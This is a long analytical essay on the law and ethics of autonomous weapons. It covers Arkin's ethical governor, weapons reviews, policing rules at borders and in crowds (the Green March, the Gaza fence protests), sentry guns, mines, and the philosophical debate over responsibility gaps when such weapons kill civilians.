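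These answers are good evidence that many soldiers held attitudes dangerous to civilians, but weak evidence of how well those soldiers could tell civilians from combatants, because kicking a prisoner or smashing a door is not a targeting error. The survey did not measure how often troops shot the wrong person, so it gives no error rate to compare with a machine's. Removing anger would also prevent only some killings. Arkin's own list of reasons why armies kill civilians includes punishing a population and gaining a strategic advantage. Commanders can calmly order killings for those reasons, and a robot without feelings would carry out the orders unless someone had programmed it to refuse.

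Arkin tried to design that refusal. With two colleagues at Georgia Tech, and with money from the US Army, he built a prototype "ethical governor" and ran it in a simulator. The name comes from the device that keeps a steam engine within safe limits. The governor sits between the software that proposes an action and the hardware that would carry it out, and it blocks any use of lethal force that fails one of four checks:

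1. The certainty that the target is a combatant must exceed a threshold that people set before the mission.
2. No prohibition may apply. The prohibitions taken from the laws of war are held in a permanent store, which can be changed only with a special two-key permission. One of them forbids strikes near a cultural landmark.
3. At least one of the mission's rules of engagement must require force. If none does, the robot holds its fire.
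4. The program searches the available weapons and firing positions for the least harmful way to hit the target, and abandons the attack if even that would do too much harm.

If a target has surrendered or been wounded, the system treats the person as a noncombatant and notifies friendly troops to take a prisoner.

The governor relies on other software to recognise fighters and signs of surrender, and to give a figure for how certain each finding is. The design assumes that these findings will be accurate. Arkin lists telling combatants from noncombatants among the "daunting problems" still to solve. People also have to set the threshold in the first check. The governor could therefore enforce any of the three standards once someone had turned it into numbers, but it does not help anyone choose one. It also would not reliably stop a government that wanted to punish civilians, because operators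 can override its constraints.

Noel Sharkey's objection that robots cannot tell civilians from combatants, which he repeated in 2010, was about the technology of its time, and only new tests can show whether it still holds. Klonowska and Woodcock, two legal scholars whom Sari cites, raise an objection that better technology would not remove. They see a "replacement fallacy" in attempts to assign whole tasks either to people or to machines. Armies can also have people and machines share a task. A soldier who watches through a robot's sensors from a safe distance has less reason to fire early, so an army could gain much of what Arkin hopes for while still having a person choose each target.

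### Reviewing a weapon before use

Under Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, states that have joined the Protocol must decide whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances before they adopt it. According to the ICRC, reviewers must understand an autonomous weapon well enough to predict and explain what it will do in its normal or expected use. They must review it again if a change, including one produced by machine learning, affects how it selects or strikes targets.

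Reviewers could not prove that a weapon makes no mistakes. If it makes none in *n* independent trials, they can be 95 percent confident only that its error rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*. To show with the same confidence that it wrongly flags fewer than one civilian in 2,000, they would need about 6,000 encounters with civilians and no errors. That is roughly the error rate at which nine in ten flags would be right in the earlier example. For one in 10,000, they would need about 30,000 encounters. The test conditions would also have to resemble those in which the army meant to use the weapon. Under the strictest standard, reviewers would therefore mostly identify known kinds of failure and keep the weapon away from places where they could occur. Wood notes, for instance, that some anti-tank weapons may strike construction or farm machinery, so reviewers could exclude building sites and farmland.

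To apply the soldier standard, reviewers would have to put soldiers through the same trials as the machine. The soldiers should be free to do what they would do on patrol, such as shouting a warning or walking closer, because otherwise the comparison would favour the machine. But nobody can ethically make them fear for their lives in a test, so they would probably perform better than they do in combat. The machine might also perform better in the trials than in combat if the testers were less inventive than an enemy trying to deceive it.

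Reviewers cannot settle in advance what a reasonable commander would accept, because that depends on the particular attack. But they can provide much of the information on which the commander will later be judged, including how often the weapon fails at different distances and in different weather, and which civilian objects it confuses with targets. Under the Rendulic rule, a commander who had those results and ignored them could not call the resulting deaths an honest and reasonable mistake.

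The ICRC supports rigorous weapons reviews but does not think they can replace agreed international limits, because states disagree about what the existing law requires. If 60 percent of the targets a weapon flagged in tests were lawful, a reviewer using Norway's manual could conclude that its targets were more likely than not to be lawful, but a French reviewer could hardly call the same result reasonable certainty.

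## Unarmed crowds facing a defender's weapons

Even the most lenient test of certainty, such as Norway's, rules out an attack when nobody in view is fighting. A weapon guarding a border may often be in this situation, because the people who approach it can be migrants, demonstrators or farmers. A defender may feel entitled to shoot more freely than an attacker, because these people came to the weapon.

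International humanitarian law holds defenders to the same rules as attackers, because Article 49 of Additional Protocol I counts violence "in offence or in defence" as an attack. The ICRC notes that this applies in whatever territory the violence takes place. In 2001 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia relied on Article 49 when it tried Dario Kordić, a Bosnian Croat politician, and Mario Čerkez, a brigade commander. The judges wrote, in a passage reproduced by the Case Matrix Network, which collects war crimes law, that who used force first is irrelevant to whether an attack on civilians was unlawful. A state may be entitled to fight in self-defence, but this does not expand the group of people its soldiers or machines may shoot.

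### When the rules of policing apply

Law-enforcement rules govern force outside armed conflict. They also cover some of the force armies use during a conflict, because troops holding a border or an occupied town have to deal with looters, smugglers and rioters taking no part in the hostilities. The main standards are a code of conduct for police, which the UN General Assembly adopted in 1979, and the Basic Principles on firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990.

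Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) derives three tests from these texts, and a killing must pass all of them. Force must be necessary for a legitimate aim. It must also be proportionate to the threat, so police weigh the harm they would do against the harm the person threatens. Unlike in war, military advantage does not count. Lethal force must be a last resort, "strictly unavoidable in order to protect life". Before shooting, officers are normally expected to identify themselves, give a clear warning and leave time for people to obey. They should try persuasion, barriers or arrest first if these could work. Protecting a fence, or even territory, does not by itself justify killing anyone.

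Christof Heyns, a South African lawyer who reported to the UN on unlawful killings, warned in *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) that autonomous weapons would have difficulty meeting these stricter rules. He accepted that such weapons might sometimes comply with the law of war, for example if they only returned fire on a traditional battlefield. He was more worried that governments might use them at home to suppress demonstrations or to fight "wars" against drugs.

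A target profile is poorly suited to policing because it only describes how a person registers on a sensor. Whether force is a last resort depends largely on facts about other people. If a man with a bag keeps walking towards a gate after a loudspeaker has told him to stop, whether guards may shoot him depends on what he intends, whether he heard and understood the warning, whether they could close the gate, and whether anyone is close enough for him to hurt. A camera trained on him records few of these things. Human Rights Watch adds that people may behave oddly in front of an armed machine, and that software could mistake their fear for a threat.

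Crowds make the problem worse. Peaceful demonstrators may wear helmets or gas masks and carry mock weapons, and pushing and shoving do not make an assembly legally violent. One person's violence also does not remove the protection of the people nearby. In 2020 the UN Human Rights Committee, which interprets the main treaty on civil and political rights, concluded that police must never use fully autonomous lethal weapons at an assembly. Its interpretations carry weight but do not bind states the way the treaty does.

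Human Rights Watch also predicts that machines will probably never read a tense situation as well as people do, and that a weapon is unlikely ever to talk someone out of violence. These predictions are weaker than the rest of its case. Language models already converse fluently in many languages, and an armed machine with a loudspeaker might negotiate better than a tired conscript who speaks only one. But the machine would still need to know what other options the guards had, and someone would have to give it the authority to use them.

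### The Green March

In November 1975 about 350,000 unarmed Moroccans joined a march on Western Sahara, a desert territory that Spain had claimed since 1884. King Hassan II had called for volunteers to press Morocco's claim to the land, and they carried flags, Korans and his portrait. Spain had pulled its troops back several kilometres from the border to a defensive line behind minefields. When the marchers crossed the border on 6 November, the Spanish soldiers held their fire. The marchers halted before they reached the mines, and three days later Hassan called them home.

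Tony Hodges, a historian of the conflict, describes an understanding between the two governments that the march would stop short of the Spanish line. Spain's commanders therefore knew that the crowd was supposed to stop, which they could not have learned by watching it. On 14 November, while its dictator Francisco Franco was dying, Spain agreed to hand over administration of the territory to Morocco and Mauritania.

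If automated guns had stood on the border itself, every marcher would have fitted a profile such as "a person walking south across this line". As far as anyone knows, hardly any of the marchers were fighters, so nearly every alarm would have been false, however good the sensors. The programmers would have had to decide beforehand whether crossing a border counts as a threat to life. They would also have needed a way to warn a column many kilometres long, in which the people at the front might have been unable to turn round because of the people behind. The guns would also have had to treat the marchers differently from the Moroccan soldiers who had entered the territory further east a week earlier.

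The UN standards on firearms did not exist in 1975, but under them the programmers' first decision would be easy, because unarmed people walking into a desert do not threaten anyone's life. Spain gave up the territory within days, so its restraint may have weakened its position, but shooting probably would not have saved Spanish rule. Spain had already promised to leave, and its government did not want a colonial war while Franco was dying.

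Spanish officers could have switched off automated guns once the governments had reached their understanding, but they had no way to switch off a minefield. If the marchers had continued, the mines would have killed people whom the soldiers might have chosen to spare.

### The Gaza fence

Palestinians in Gaza protested along the fence with Israel on most Fridays from 30 March 2018 until December 2019. They demanded an end to Israel's blockade and the return of refugees to land that is now in Israel. Some threw stones and firebombs, cut the wire or flew burning kites over the fence, and on some days people fired guns or threw explosives at Israeli soldiers. Over that period, the UN's humanitarian office recorded 214 Palestinian deaths and more than 36,000 injuries, many from tear gas.

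A UN commission investigated the first nine months. According to the UN Human Rights Council's *Report of the independent international commission of inquiry on the protests* (2019), Israeli forces killed 189 people at the protest sites, 183 of them with live ammunition, and wounded about 6,100 others with it. Four Israeli soldiers suffered injuries during the protests, and a Palestinian sniper killed a fifth away from the protest sites. The commission recorded where the bullets struck:

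| Part of the body | People killed | People wounded |
|---|---|---|
| Head or neck | 70 | 175 |
| Torso | 101 | 401 |
| Arms | 0 | 493 |
| Legs | 12 | 4,903 |
| Several or other parts | – | 134 |

In *Yesh Din and others v. Israel Defense Forces Chief of Staff* (2018), the Supreme Court of Israel unanimously dismissed petitions from six human rights groups to forbid live fire at protesters who were not actually and imminently endangering life. It ruled on 24 May, ten days after the deadliest protest. The government told the court that it applied law-enforcement rules to the crowd by default and the rules on hostilities to individuals such as a person carrying a bomb, and the judges largely accepted this. *The Law Enforcement Paradigm Under the Laws of Armed Conflict* (2019), an American law journal article, calls this combination an entirely new framework because lawyers usually derive policing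 rules from human rights law rather than the law of war.

The judges also held that a crowd can endanger life, just as one person can. Most of the barrier was a metal fence about as high as a person, with Israeli towns a few hundred metres behind it. Anyone who got past the barbed wire on the Gaza side could be in Israel within seconds. If warnings and non-lethal means failed to remove an imminent danger, soldiers could therefore shoot at the legs of a "central inciter" or "central rioter".

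The judges never read the army's rules of engagement. The army offered to present them, along with secret intelligence, in a closed session, but the groups refused to let it explain the rules in their absence. The court warned that this refusal might lead it to presume the army was acting properly. The court also acknowledged that it had no concrete information about who the inciters were or what danger they had posed.

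The commission reached the opposite conclusion, although it also started from law-enforcement rules. It considered a threat imminent only if it was seconds away, with the attacker fully prepared and close enough to succeed. By that test, it found reasonable grounds to believe that live fire was unlawful in all but two of the incidents it examined. One of the two may have involved direct participation in hostilities, and in the other, soldiers may have faced an imminent threat. At least 29 of the dead belonged to armed groups, but the commission held that membership did not justify shooting them at a protest where they were unarmed and not fighting. That position gives members of such groups more protection than Melzer's guidance does. Israel had refused to cooperate with the commission, and its acting foreign minister dismissed the findings as "theatre of the absurd", according to The National.

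The commission's findings on the individual shootings deserve more weight, because it investigated every death and the court examined none. The army told the court that soldiers aimed only at legs unless someone was taking part in hostilities. If so, it is hard to explain why 171 of the 183 people they shot dead had wounds to the head, neck or torso, though some shots may have missed the legs they were aimed at. Leg wounds were far less deadly, but they killed 12 people, and 98 protesters had a leg partly or wholly amputated.

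The court's fear of a mass breach was reasonable. On 7 October 2023 Hamas and its allies broke through the same border and killed about 1,200 people, though they came as an armed force and did not hide in a protest. But a danger from the crowd as a whole does not show which person in it soldiers may shoot. The category of "central inciter" is meant to solve that problem, but it would make a very poor target profile. A sensor can identify the person nearest to the fence, but that person may be a leader, a bystander or a boy showing off to his friends. The commission describes a 16-year-old who died the day after soldiers shot him in the thigh as he danced alone, with his hands in the air, about 15 metres from the fence.

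### Guns that guard borders

South Korea and Israel have installed remote guns that can do part of a border guard's work. In 2010, South Korea began trials of the SGR-A1, built by Samsung Techwin, in the demilitarised zone on its border with North Korea. The gun detects people by their heat and movement. Heyns reported in 2013 that people operated these guns, but that the guns had an "automatic mode". A Samsung engineer told the magazine *IEEE Spectrum* in 2007 that a human should make the final decision to shoot, and a company spokesman said in 2010 that the guns could not fire on their own at what they detected.

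The simplest explanation for these conflicting accounts is that Samsung designed an automatic mode and the army did not enable it, but no public record settles the matter. The makers of a later South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, told the BBC in 2015 that their first version could fire automatically and that customers had asked for safeguards. An operator now has to enter a password before the gun can shoot.

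Israel's Sentry Tech, made by the arms company Rafael, is a line of machine guns in armoured turrets along the Gaza fence. When sensors detect someone, a soldier in a control room studies the video from the gun's camera, asks a commander for permission and fires by remote control. *Defense News* reported in 2007 that the army hoped to automate the whole sequence eventually but would keep a person involved at first. Later press accounts still describe remote control, so on the available evidence Sentry Tech is not an autonomous weapon.

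Remotely controlled guns depend on a communications link to their operators. On 7 October 2023, Hamas used small drones to drop explosives on the guns and on communications towers. A gun that could select targets by itself might have kept firing after losing its link, which is a serious argument for autonomy at a border where an armed attack is likely. But the attackers took about 250 hostages back through the border, and a gun without an operator would have had to distinguish the hostages from their captors.

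### The comparison with mines

The anti-personnel mine is a much older way to guard a perimeter. The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 bans only mines designed to explode because a person is present, comes near or touches them. A Claymore, an American mine that fires steel balls, is therefore illegal with a tripwire but lawful if a soldier watches the ground and presses a switch. Legality thus depends on whether the victim or a soldier sets off the explosion, and critics of autonomous weapons want a similar rule. The treaty would not cover a sentry gun in automatic mode because the gun is not a mine, though it too would fire because somebody had come near.

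An autonomous gun is less dangerous than a mine in some respects. Its software might recognise a child, which a pressure plate cannot do. Commanders can also switch the gun off or take it away when the fighting ends, while mines can kill for decades. *Landmine Monitor*, a yearly survey by campaigners for the mine ban, recorded 5,757 casualties from mines and other leftover explosives in 2023, and 84 percent of those whose status was known were civilians. The gun is more dangerous in other respects, because it can hit people hundreds of metres away and keep firing into a crowd, while a mine usually explodes once, under someone who has walked up to it.

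Five European countries have left the Mine Ban Treaty. Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania left in December 2025, Finland in January 2026 and Poland in February 2026. All five cited the threat from Russia, which never joined. Ukraine declared in 2025 that it was suspending the treaty, though a state at war cannot complete a withdrawal until the war ends.

These departures are good evidence that governments will abandon a weapons ban if they think an invasion is likely, which matters for any future ban on autonomous weapons. They are not evidence that mines have become safer for civilians. Since 2021, thousands of unarmed migrants have tried to enter Poland from Belarus, and Poland accuses the Belarusian government of sending them. Polish officials have said they would lay mines only if a Russian attack were a realistic threat. But migrants might still be near the border then, and other people might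 be fleeing the war.

### Fences and warning signs

Supporters of automated perimeters reply that an army can fence off a strip of land, put up warning signs and let the weapon fire only inside that strip. Anyone who climbs the fence, they argue, has ignored a clear warning. Armies already use barriers in this way, although the ICRC cautions that such measures are not always effective.

Warnings do not always keep people away, as the protests at the Gaza fence showed. According to the Supreme Court of Israel, residents knew about both the barrier and the restricted strip beside it. The army sent warnings before the first protest and urged bus companies not to bring people, but about 41,000 came that day, and about 45,000 came on 14 May. Warnings also do not reach everyone. At least two of the people Israeli soldiers shot dead at the protests were deaf. Others in such a crowd might be unable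 to read, or too young to understand the danger.

Ignoring a warning sign does not make someone a lawful target, even if they understood it. Trespassing does not make a person a member of an armed force, nor is it direct participation in hostilities, and law-enforcement rules allow guards to arrest a trespasser but not to kill one who threatens nobody. The 1996 protocol on mines, which the five European countries still have to obey, reflects this. An army that lays anti-personnel mines that do not destroy themselves must mark and fence the area and have soldiers monitor it, to ensure the "effective exclusion of civilians". Putting up signs and then watching civilians walk past them does not meet that standard.

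A zone can work if it keeps people out. The Korean demilitarised zone is about four kilometres wide, with fences, mines and guard posts, and very few civilians enter the stretches near the border line. But some people who cross it from the north are defectors. In July 2025 South Korean surveillance equipment detected a North Korean man near the border line. He hid without moving for much of the day, and after dark soldiers approached him, identified themselves and led him to safety. The operation took about 20 hours, and he turned out to be an unarmed civilian. A gun set to shoot anyone crossing from the north would probably have killed him before soldiers could reach him.

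An army could defend the perimeter with less lethal weapons. Heyns thought robots might one day immobilise or disarm people instead of killing them, and Israel has used a drone to drop tear gas at the Gaza fence. If the software in such a weapon makes a mistake, the victim is more likely to survive than if it had controlled an automatic gun. But tear gas can also kill, as can the panic it causes in a packed crowd, so the operators would still need to judge whether using it was necessary.

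### Refusing to fire and holding fire

Many rulers have fallen because their soldiers refused to shoot at unarmed people. In Manila in February 1986, marines loyal to President Ferdinand Marcos halted their armoured vehicles in front of a praying crowd and turned back. Marcos fled the country within days. Human Rights Watch points out that a machine has no natural inhibition against killing, and Heyns repeats the observation that robots do not question their commanders. A government with armed robots could therefore suppress a protest with a few loyal technicians instead of thousands of obedient soldiers.

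The best-known data on defections come from *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), by the American political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. The book compares 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to topple a government, end an occupation or break away from a state. About 53 percent of the nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26 percent of the violent ones. A nonviolent campaign's odds of success were about 46 times higher if members of the security forces defected.

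That ratio overstates how much refusal to fire contributes. Soldiers often change sides because they can see that the government is losing, so some defections result from a campaign's success rather than cause it. Chenoweth and Stephan also counted defections in general, including those of officers who joined the opposition without being ordered to shoot. And refusal by some soldiers may not be enough. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian would not lead his troops against the demonstrators, but other commanders obeyed, and their soldiers killed at least hundreds of people. Still, the Manila case is hard to explain if refusals make no difference, and a machine that follows orders would not refuse.

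This restraint seems weaker when the crowd is foreign. In most of the campaigns in the data, soldiers faced people from their own country, whereas a border guard usually faces strangers whom the government has described as a threat. Israel posted more than 100 snipers at the Gaza fence before the first protest. An Israeli human rights group urged soldiers to disobey orders to shoot unarmed protesters, but there is no sign that many refused. Replacing the snipers with machines would have removed less restraint than replacing the marines in Manila.

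Arkin's point that a robot without fear can hold its fire (or "shoot second", in a phrase Heyns quotes) also applies to crowds. Frightened soldiers have killed demonstrators. At Kent State University in Ohio in 1970, National Guardsmen shot at students for 13 seconds and killed four, the nearest about 80 metres away. Several guardsmen said they had feared for their lives. A machine would have had no reason to shoot at that distance, unless it was programmed to treat its own destruction as a threat to life.

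Fear explains much less about the deaths in Gaza. The snipers fired from earth mounds behind a fence and trenches, and many of the people they hit were 100 to 300 metres away. The commission found reasonable grounds to believe that the snipers deliberately shot children, clearly marked paramedics and journalists, and people on crutches or in wheelchairs, after seeing who they were. If that is right, the snipers shot these people because they believed they were allowed to, or knew they could do so without punishment, and calmer snipers or better cameras would not have saved them. A machine programmed with the same permissions might have killed many of the same people.

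An operator who fires a gun by remote control is also safe from the crowd but, unlike a machine, can refuse an order to shoot. Arkin designed his ethical governor to stop a robot from carrying out such an order, but a government determined to fire on a crowd would have little reason to leave it switched on.

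## Moral responsibility for killings by autonomous weapons

A commander who uses an autonomous gun to fire on a crowd is responsible for the people it kills. Responsibility is harder to assign when nobody wanted the victim dead. Suppose an army sets up an autonomous gun to guard the fence of an ammunition depot. At dusk a farmer walks along the fence with a spade on his shoulder. The gun's software labels the spade a rifle, and the gun kills him.

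Some philosophers think that when an autonomous weapon wrongfully kills someone, nobody might be morally responsible, and that armies should therefore not use such weapons. A wrongful harm caused by a machine is called a responsibility gap if it would be unfair to hold any person responsible for it. Someone who is morally responsible can fairly be blamed, or at least must explain what they did, whether or not a court could convict them.

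### Control and knowledge

Andreas Matthias named the problem and stated it in general form in *The responsibility gap* (2004). He holds that people are responsible for an outcome only if they had control over it and knew the relevant facts. With ordinary machines, the maker passes control to the user through the operating manual. Someone who burns the house down with a candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

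A machine that keeps learning while in use makes it harder to hold its owner or manufacturer responsible for what it does. Matthias imagines a lift that has adapted its program to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor. The building's owner gave no wrong command, and the manufacturer could no longer predict what the lift would do. Matthias doesn't expect society to give up such machines, so he thinks it will have to face the gap in responsibility they create.

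The depot gun need not learn anything after the army installs it. Its makers can therefore test the same software that will later run at the fence, which the makers of the lift could not do. But Matthias also points out that nobody can look inside a neural network to see what it has failed to learn, and this applies to the gun as well. The two conditions apply to the three candidates for responsibility as follows:

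| Candidate | Control over the farmer's death | Knowledge of what might happen |
|---|---|---|
| Programmers | They chose the training pictures and the score that triggers a shot, but not the gun's position | They know how often the gun erred in tests, but perhaps not that farmers use the path |
| Commander | Decides whether, where and when to switch the gun on, but does not pick the farmer | Knows who lives nearby, and knows the test results if someone passed them on |
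| The gun | Its software triggers the shot | It has no understanding that it is killing a man |

### Sparrow's argument

Three years after Matthias, Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, turned the gap into an argument against autonomous weapons:

1. Armies fight justly only if it is possible to hold someone responsible for the deaths they cause, above all the deaths of civilians.
2. It is unfair to hold programmers responsible for what a weapon does by its own choice.
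3. It is unfair to hold commanders responsible either, because their orders do not determine what the weapon chooses.
4. Nobody can hold the machine responsible, because nobody can punish it.
5. No other candidate is left, so armies should not use these weapons.

Sparrow bases the first premise on respect. He argues that an army treats its enemies like vermin if no one accepts responsibility for killing them. He also argues that relatives of the dead are entitled to know who killed them and why, and that courts could not prosecute war crimes if nobody was responsible for them. He accepts that no one is to blame for some accidents in war, but he objects to weapons that typically cause deaths for which no one is to blame. He thinks anti-personnel mines are wrong partly for this reason.

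Programmers are not responsible if they warned the army that the weapon sometimes attacks the wrong targets, because the army then takes on the responsibility. They are also not responsible if the weapon learned from experience and made choices they could neither predict nor control. Sparrow compares these programmers to parents, who are not responsible for what their children do after leaving home. For much the same reason, a commander is not responsible if the weapon really chooses its own targets.

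Sparrow argues that punishing a machine makes sense only if it can suffer in a way that would move us to sympathy. Such a machine would be a moral person, so sending it to war in place of a soldier would still put a person in danger. He expects future weapons to resemble child soldiers, who act too independently for their commanders to control them but are too immature to be responsible for what they do.

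Sparrow's main example is a very different weapon from the depot gun, an aircraft run by advanced artificial intelligence that deliberately bombs soldiers it knows have surrendered, perhaps because guarding prisoners would take too many resources. Sparrow concedes that using a merely unpredictable weapon may be like firing long-range artillery, where the commander remains responsible when a shell lands off target. A gun whose software mistakes a spade for a rifle seems to fit this comparison. On Sparrow's account, then, most autonomous weapons now in service leave no gap in responsibility.

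### Whether every death needs someone to blame

In *Just War and Robots' Killings*, Simpson and Müller (2016) reject the idea that a weapon is wrong because nobody is to blame for some of the deaths it causes. They draw an analogy with bridges, which engineers build to withstand certain loads and weather. This required reliability is the bridge's tolerance level. If the bridge collapses under conditions it should have survived, the engineer, the inspector or a user is to blame. If it collapses in a flood that comes once in 300 years, people may die without anyone being at fault, because a stronger bridge would have used money needed elsewhere.

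Simpson and Müller would assign blame for a weapon's errors by dividing up the duty to prevent them. Public authorities would set the weapon's tolerance level, meaning the rate of error it is allowed, engineers would have to meet it, and commanders would have to keep to the permitted conditions of use. Anyone who failed in one of these duties would be to blame for the deaths that followed. But if the tolerance level allowed a weapon to attack one civilian for every 100 combatants, and everyone did their job, nobody would be to blame for that civilian's death. They think this can be acceptable if the weapon puts civilians at less risk than an army of human soldiers would, and if the risk is as low as the technology allows.

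People who drive over a bridge choose to do so and benefit from it, whereas the farmer never agreed to have a gun beside his path. Simpson and Müller answer that civilians also benefit if the weapon replaces soldiers who would have killed more of them, just as people in a valley benefit from a dam that might burst but prevents worse floods. This answer holds if the alternative is frightened soldiers firing at shapes in the dark, but not if a better fence or a sentry who shouts a warning could protect the depot instead.

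Average risk can also fall while the risk to some people rises. Simpson and Müller discuss a population of 20 million in which everyone has a 1 in 500,000 chance of dying, so 40 deaths are expected. One policy cuts the expected deaths to 11, but only by raising the risk for one million people to 1 in 100,000, five times what it was. They object to this because they think precautions should aim at the safety of each person affected. A gun that mistakes tools for rifles could have the same effect, making villagers safer on average while putting farmers in more danger. It would then fail their test, even if it killed fewer people than soldiers would.

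Simpson and Müller's argument is strongest when the machine is clearly better for everyone. Filler (2026) adds in *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* that commanders may also do wrong by refusing artificial intelligence that could reasonably have reduced harm to civilians. That seems right, but it means a person has to answer for the choice whether they use the technology or refuse it. Simpson and Müller also separate responsibility from blame, saying that a company selling a useful drug may owe compensation for rare side effects even if it did nothing wrong. An army could likewise owe the farmer's family an explanation and compensation even if no one deserved punishment, which would meet part of Sparrow's demand.

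### What a commander controls

Himmelreich (2019) argues in *Responsibility for Killer Robots* that commanders are responsible for the risks they take. On his strict definition, a commander controls an outcome if some order would bring it about in all relevantly similar situations, and if it would not happen in any of them without that order. By this test, the depot commander controls whether the gun puts anyone at risk, but not whether the farmer dies. On a slightly different evening, the spade might lie at another angle and the gun might not fire.

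Himmelreich thinks this is enough control for responsibility. He imagines a killer who holds two captives and starts a machine that will kill one of them at random. The killer cannot control which one dies, but no one would accept that as an excuse. Good intentions do not remove responsibility either. The head of a mountain rescue team who sends rangers out in dangerous conditions must answer for the decision if one of them dies, even if it was right. Whether a commander also deserves blame depends on the evidence available and on whether the decision was negligent or reckless.

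He sets out the dispute as three claims that cannot all be true. Applied to the depot, they are:

- The commander had no control over the farmer's death.
- Responsibility requires control.
- The commander is responsible for the farmer's death.

Himmelreich gives up the last claim and says that, strictly speaking, the commander is responsible for taking the risk. Other philosophers give up the second because they believe people can be responsible for outcomes determined by luck. The same puzzle arises when two drivers speed and only one hits a child. In *Responsibility Gaps and Technology*, Oimann and Tollon connect the debate about machines with these older disputes.

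Simpson and Müller use Sparrow's comparison with child soldiers to argue against him. Joseph Kony's Lord's Resistance Army abducted children in Uganda and neighbouring countries and made them fight. Few people doubt that Kony is responsible for the killings those children carried out. Kony wanted the killings, and most commanders of autonomous weapons would not, but someone who carelessly gives a learner the keys to a car is also responsible for the harm that results. Giving a dangerous task to someone who is not competent to do it is itself a reason for blame. This is a good reply to Sparrow because it holds however many choices the child or the machine makes.

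Himmelreich's account of control is less secure. He says the commander controls the outcome that the weapon is deployed and strikes some targets or none. This is bound to be true once the weapon is on, so controlling it only means deciding whether to switch the weapon on. A mayor who opens a new road has the same kind of control over the risk of a fatal crash. Himmelreich leaves open how improbable a result can be and still count. If the commander is more responsible for the farmer's death than the mayor is for the driver's, the reason must largely be what each knew or should have found out.

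### Errors that nobody foresaw

Wood reaches a similar conclusion in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction*. He argues that a machine only carries out a process, so any breach of the law must be traceable to the person who deployed the weapon. Wood (2024) holds that in almost all cases some human is obviously responsible for deploying an autonomous weapon and for everything that follows. *Warfare* (2026), an encyclopedia entry, also treats today's weapons as tools used by operators, but adds that the argument for a responsibility gap is strongest when machines behave unpredictably.

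If Wood is right, the gun is not an agent, and the commander cannot blame it for the farmer's death. But that alone does not make the commander responsible, because nobody is responsible for some deaths, such as those caused by lightning. Wood's claim does not show that the commander could have known what the gun would do.

Wood has since accepted that this can be a serious problem. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, consider software that wrongly flags an unarmed person as a threat. If a guard decides what to do next, they can watch the video and see that the person has no weapon. If the same software controls a gun, the error may kill someone, and users "may not even know what mistakes could occur, or why". Wood and Rebera therefore expect some mistaken attacks that may be impossible to foresee. They want armies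 to train people's practical judgement about when to use such systems. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* (2026) adds that a system working at machine speed may give a commander no warning before the harm happens, in which case the commander must already know enough when switching it on.

These two papers from 2026 make the gap more plausible but change its cause. In Sparrow's argument, the commander escapes responsibility because the machine makes its own choices. Here the commander escapes only if a careful person could not have foreseen the error, which is much harder to establish. Himmelreich points out that every commander knows that weapons sometimes hit the wrong people, and that the duty to find out more grows with the stakes. Commanders who do not know what mistakes a gun will make are usually aware of their ignorance, and it is reckless for them to switch the gun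 on beside a footpath. The excuse is stronger if the army tested the gun thoroughly and had good reason to expect no civilians.

In *Bridging the responsibility gap in automated warfare*, Champagne and Tonkens propose that a person of high standing could accept "blank check" responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does. This partly answers Sparrow's worry about punishing officers unfairly, because the person would have volunteered. But agreeing to take the blame does not make someone's conduct blameworthy. Even if a general were punished, the farmer's family might not learn why the farmer was killed.

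### When someone is responsible after all

People often speak of a responsibility gap when someone is responsible but something else has gone wrong. In 2021 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci distinguished four kinds of gap, which *Crisis Governance at the Joints* (2026) lists. Only one, the culpability gap, means that no human can legitimately be blamed. In the second, the people involved cannot explain a decision. In the third, public bodies give citizens no explanation. In the fourth, nobody is aware, able or motivated enough to prevent the harm. This last gap could exist at the depot before anyone died, if no officer had the job of checking who used the path. But the person who should have given an officer that job would be responsible for not doing so.

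Suppose an autonomous gun kills a farmer because it mistook his spade for a weapon. The engineers had left farm tools out of the training pictures, a tester had noticed a problem with spades but called it minor, and an officer had put the gun beside a path without asking who walked there. Each of them is only partly responsible for the farmer's death. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and *Resolving responsibility gaps for lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2022) proposes a form of collective responsibility to deal with it.

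Committees can spread responsibility in a less obvious way. Suppose that three reviewers vote on whether the gun is accurate enough and whether the fence keeps civilians away, and that approval needs a majority on each question:

| Reviewer | Accurate enough? | Fence adequate? | Own view of the gun |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Approve |
| B | Yes | No | Reject |
| C | No | Yes | Reject |
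| Majority | Yes | Yes | Reject |

The committee approves the gun although two of its three members, B and C, think it unfit. Both can truthfully say they were against it, but each also cast a vote without which the gun would have failed, so all three share in the decision. *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025) cites a proof by Matthew Braham and Martin van Hees that a procedure of this general type can avoid both gaps and fragmented responsibility only if one person dictates the result. An army could appoint such a person, but it would lose the benefit of having others check the decision.

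**Responsibility that nobody can prove.** In another version, the commander read a test report warning that the gun confused spades with rifles, but left the gun on. After the farmer's death, the commander denies having seen the report, and the only record of who opened it has disappeared. The commander is just as much to blame without that record, but the family cannot prove it. Even when the evidence survives, the family may not see it. *Democratic Accountability for Autonomous Systems* points out that a state can hold all the evidence and disclose none of it at home. Better records and a duty to publish them would help to prove responsibility, but would not create it where none existed.

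Suppose that investigators find and publish the report the commander signed, but the government refuses to act. Everyone knows who is to blame, but nobody holds the commander to account. The same thing could happen if a sentry had shot the farmer, so this is an objection to autonomous weapons in particular only if governments find it easier to excuse a killing by calling it a machine error.

A killing leaves a true responsibility gap only if everyone involved took proper care. Suppose an autonomous gun kills a farmer carrying a spade. The engineers had included farm tools in the training pictures, and the gun had made no mistakes in thousands of trials with people carrying them. The army had put up an outer fence and checked it every day. But an hour before the farmer came, a falling tree broke the fence, and low sun on his wet spade produced an image unlike any in the tests. No one could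 fairly blame the engineers or the commander for his death, though the commander would still owe his family an explanation.

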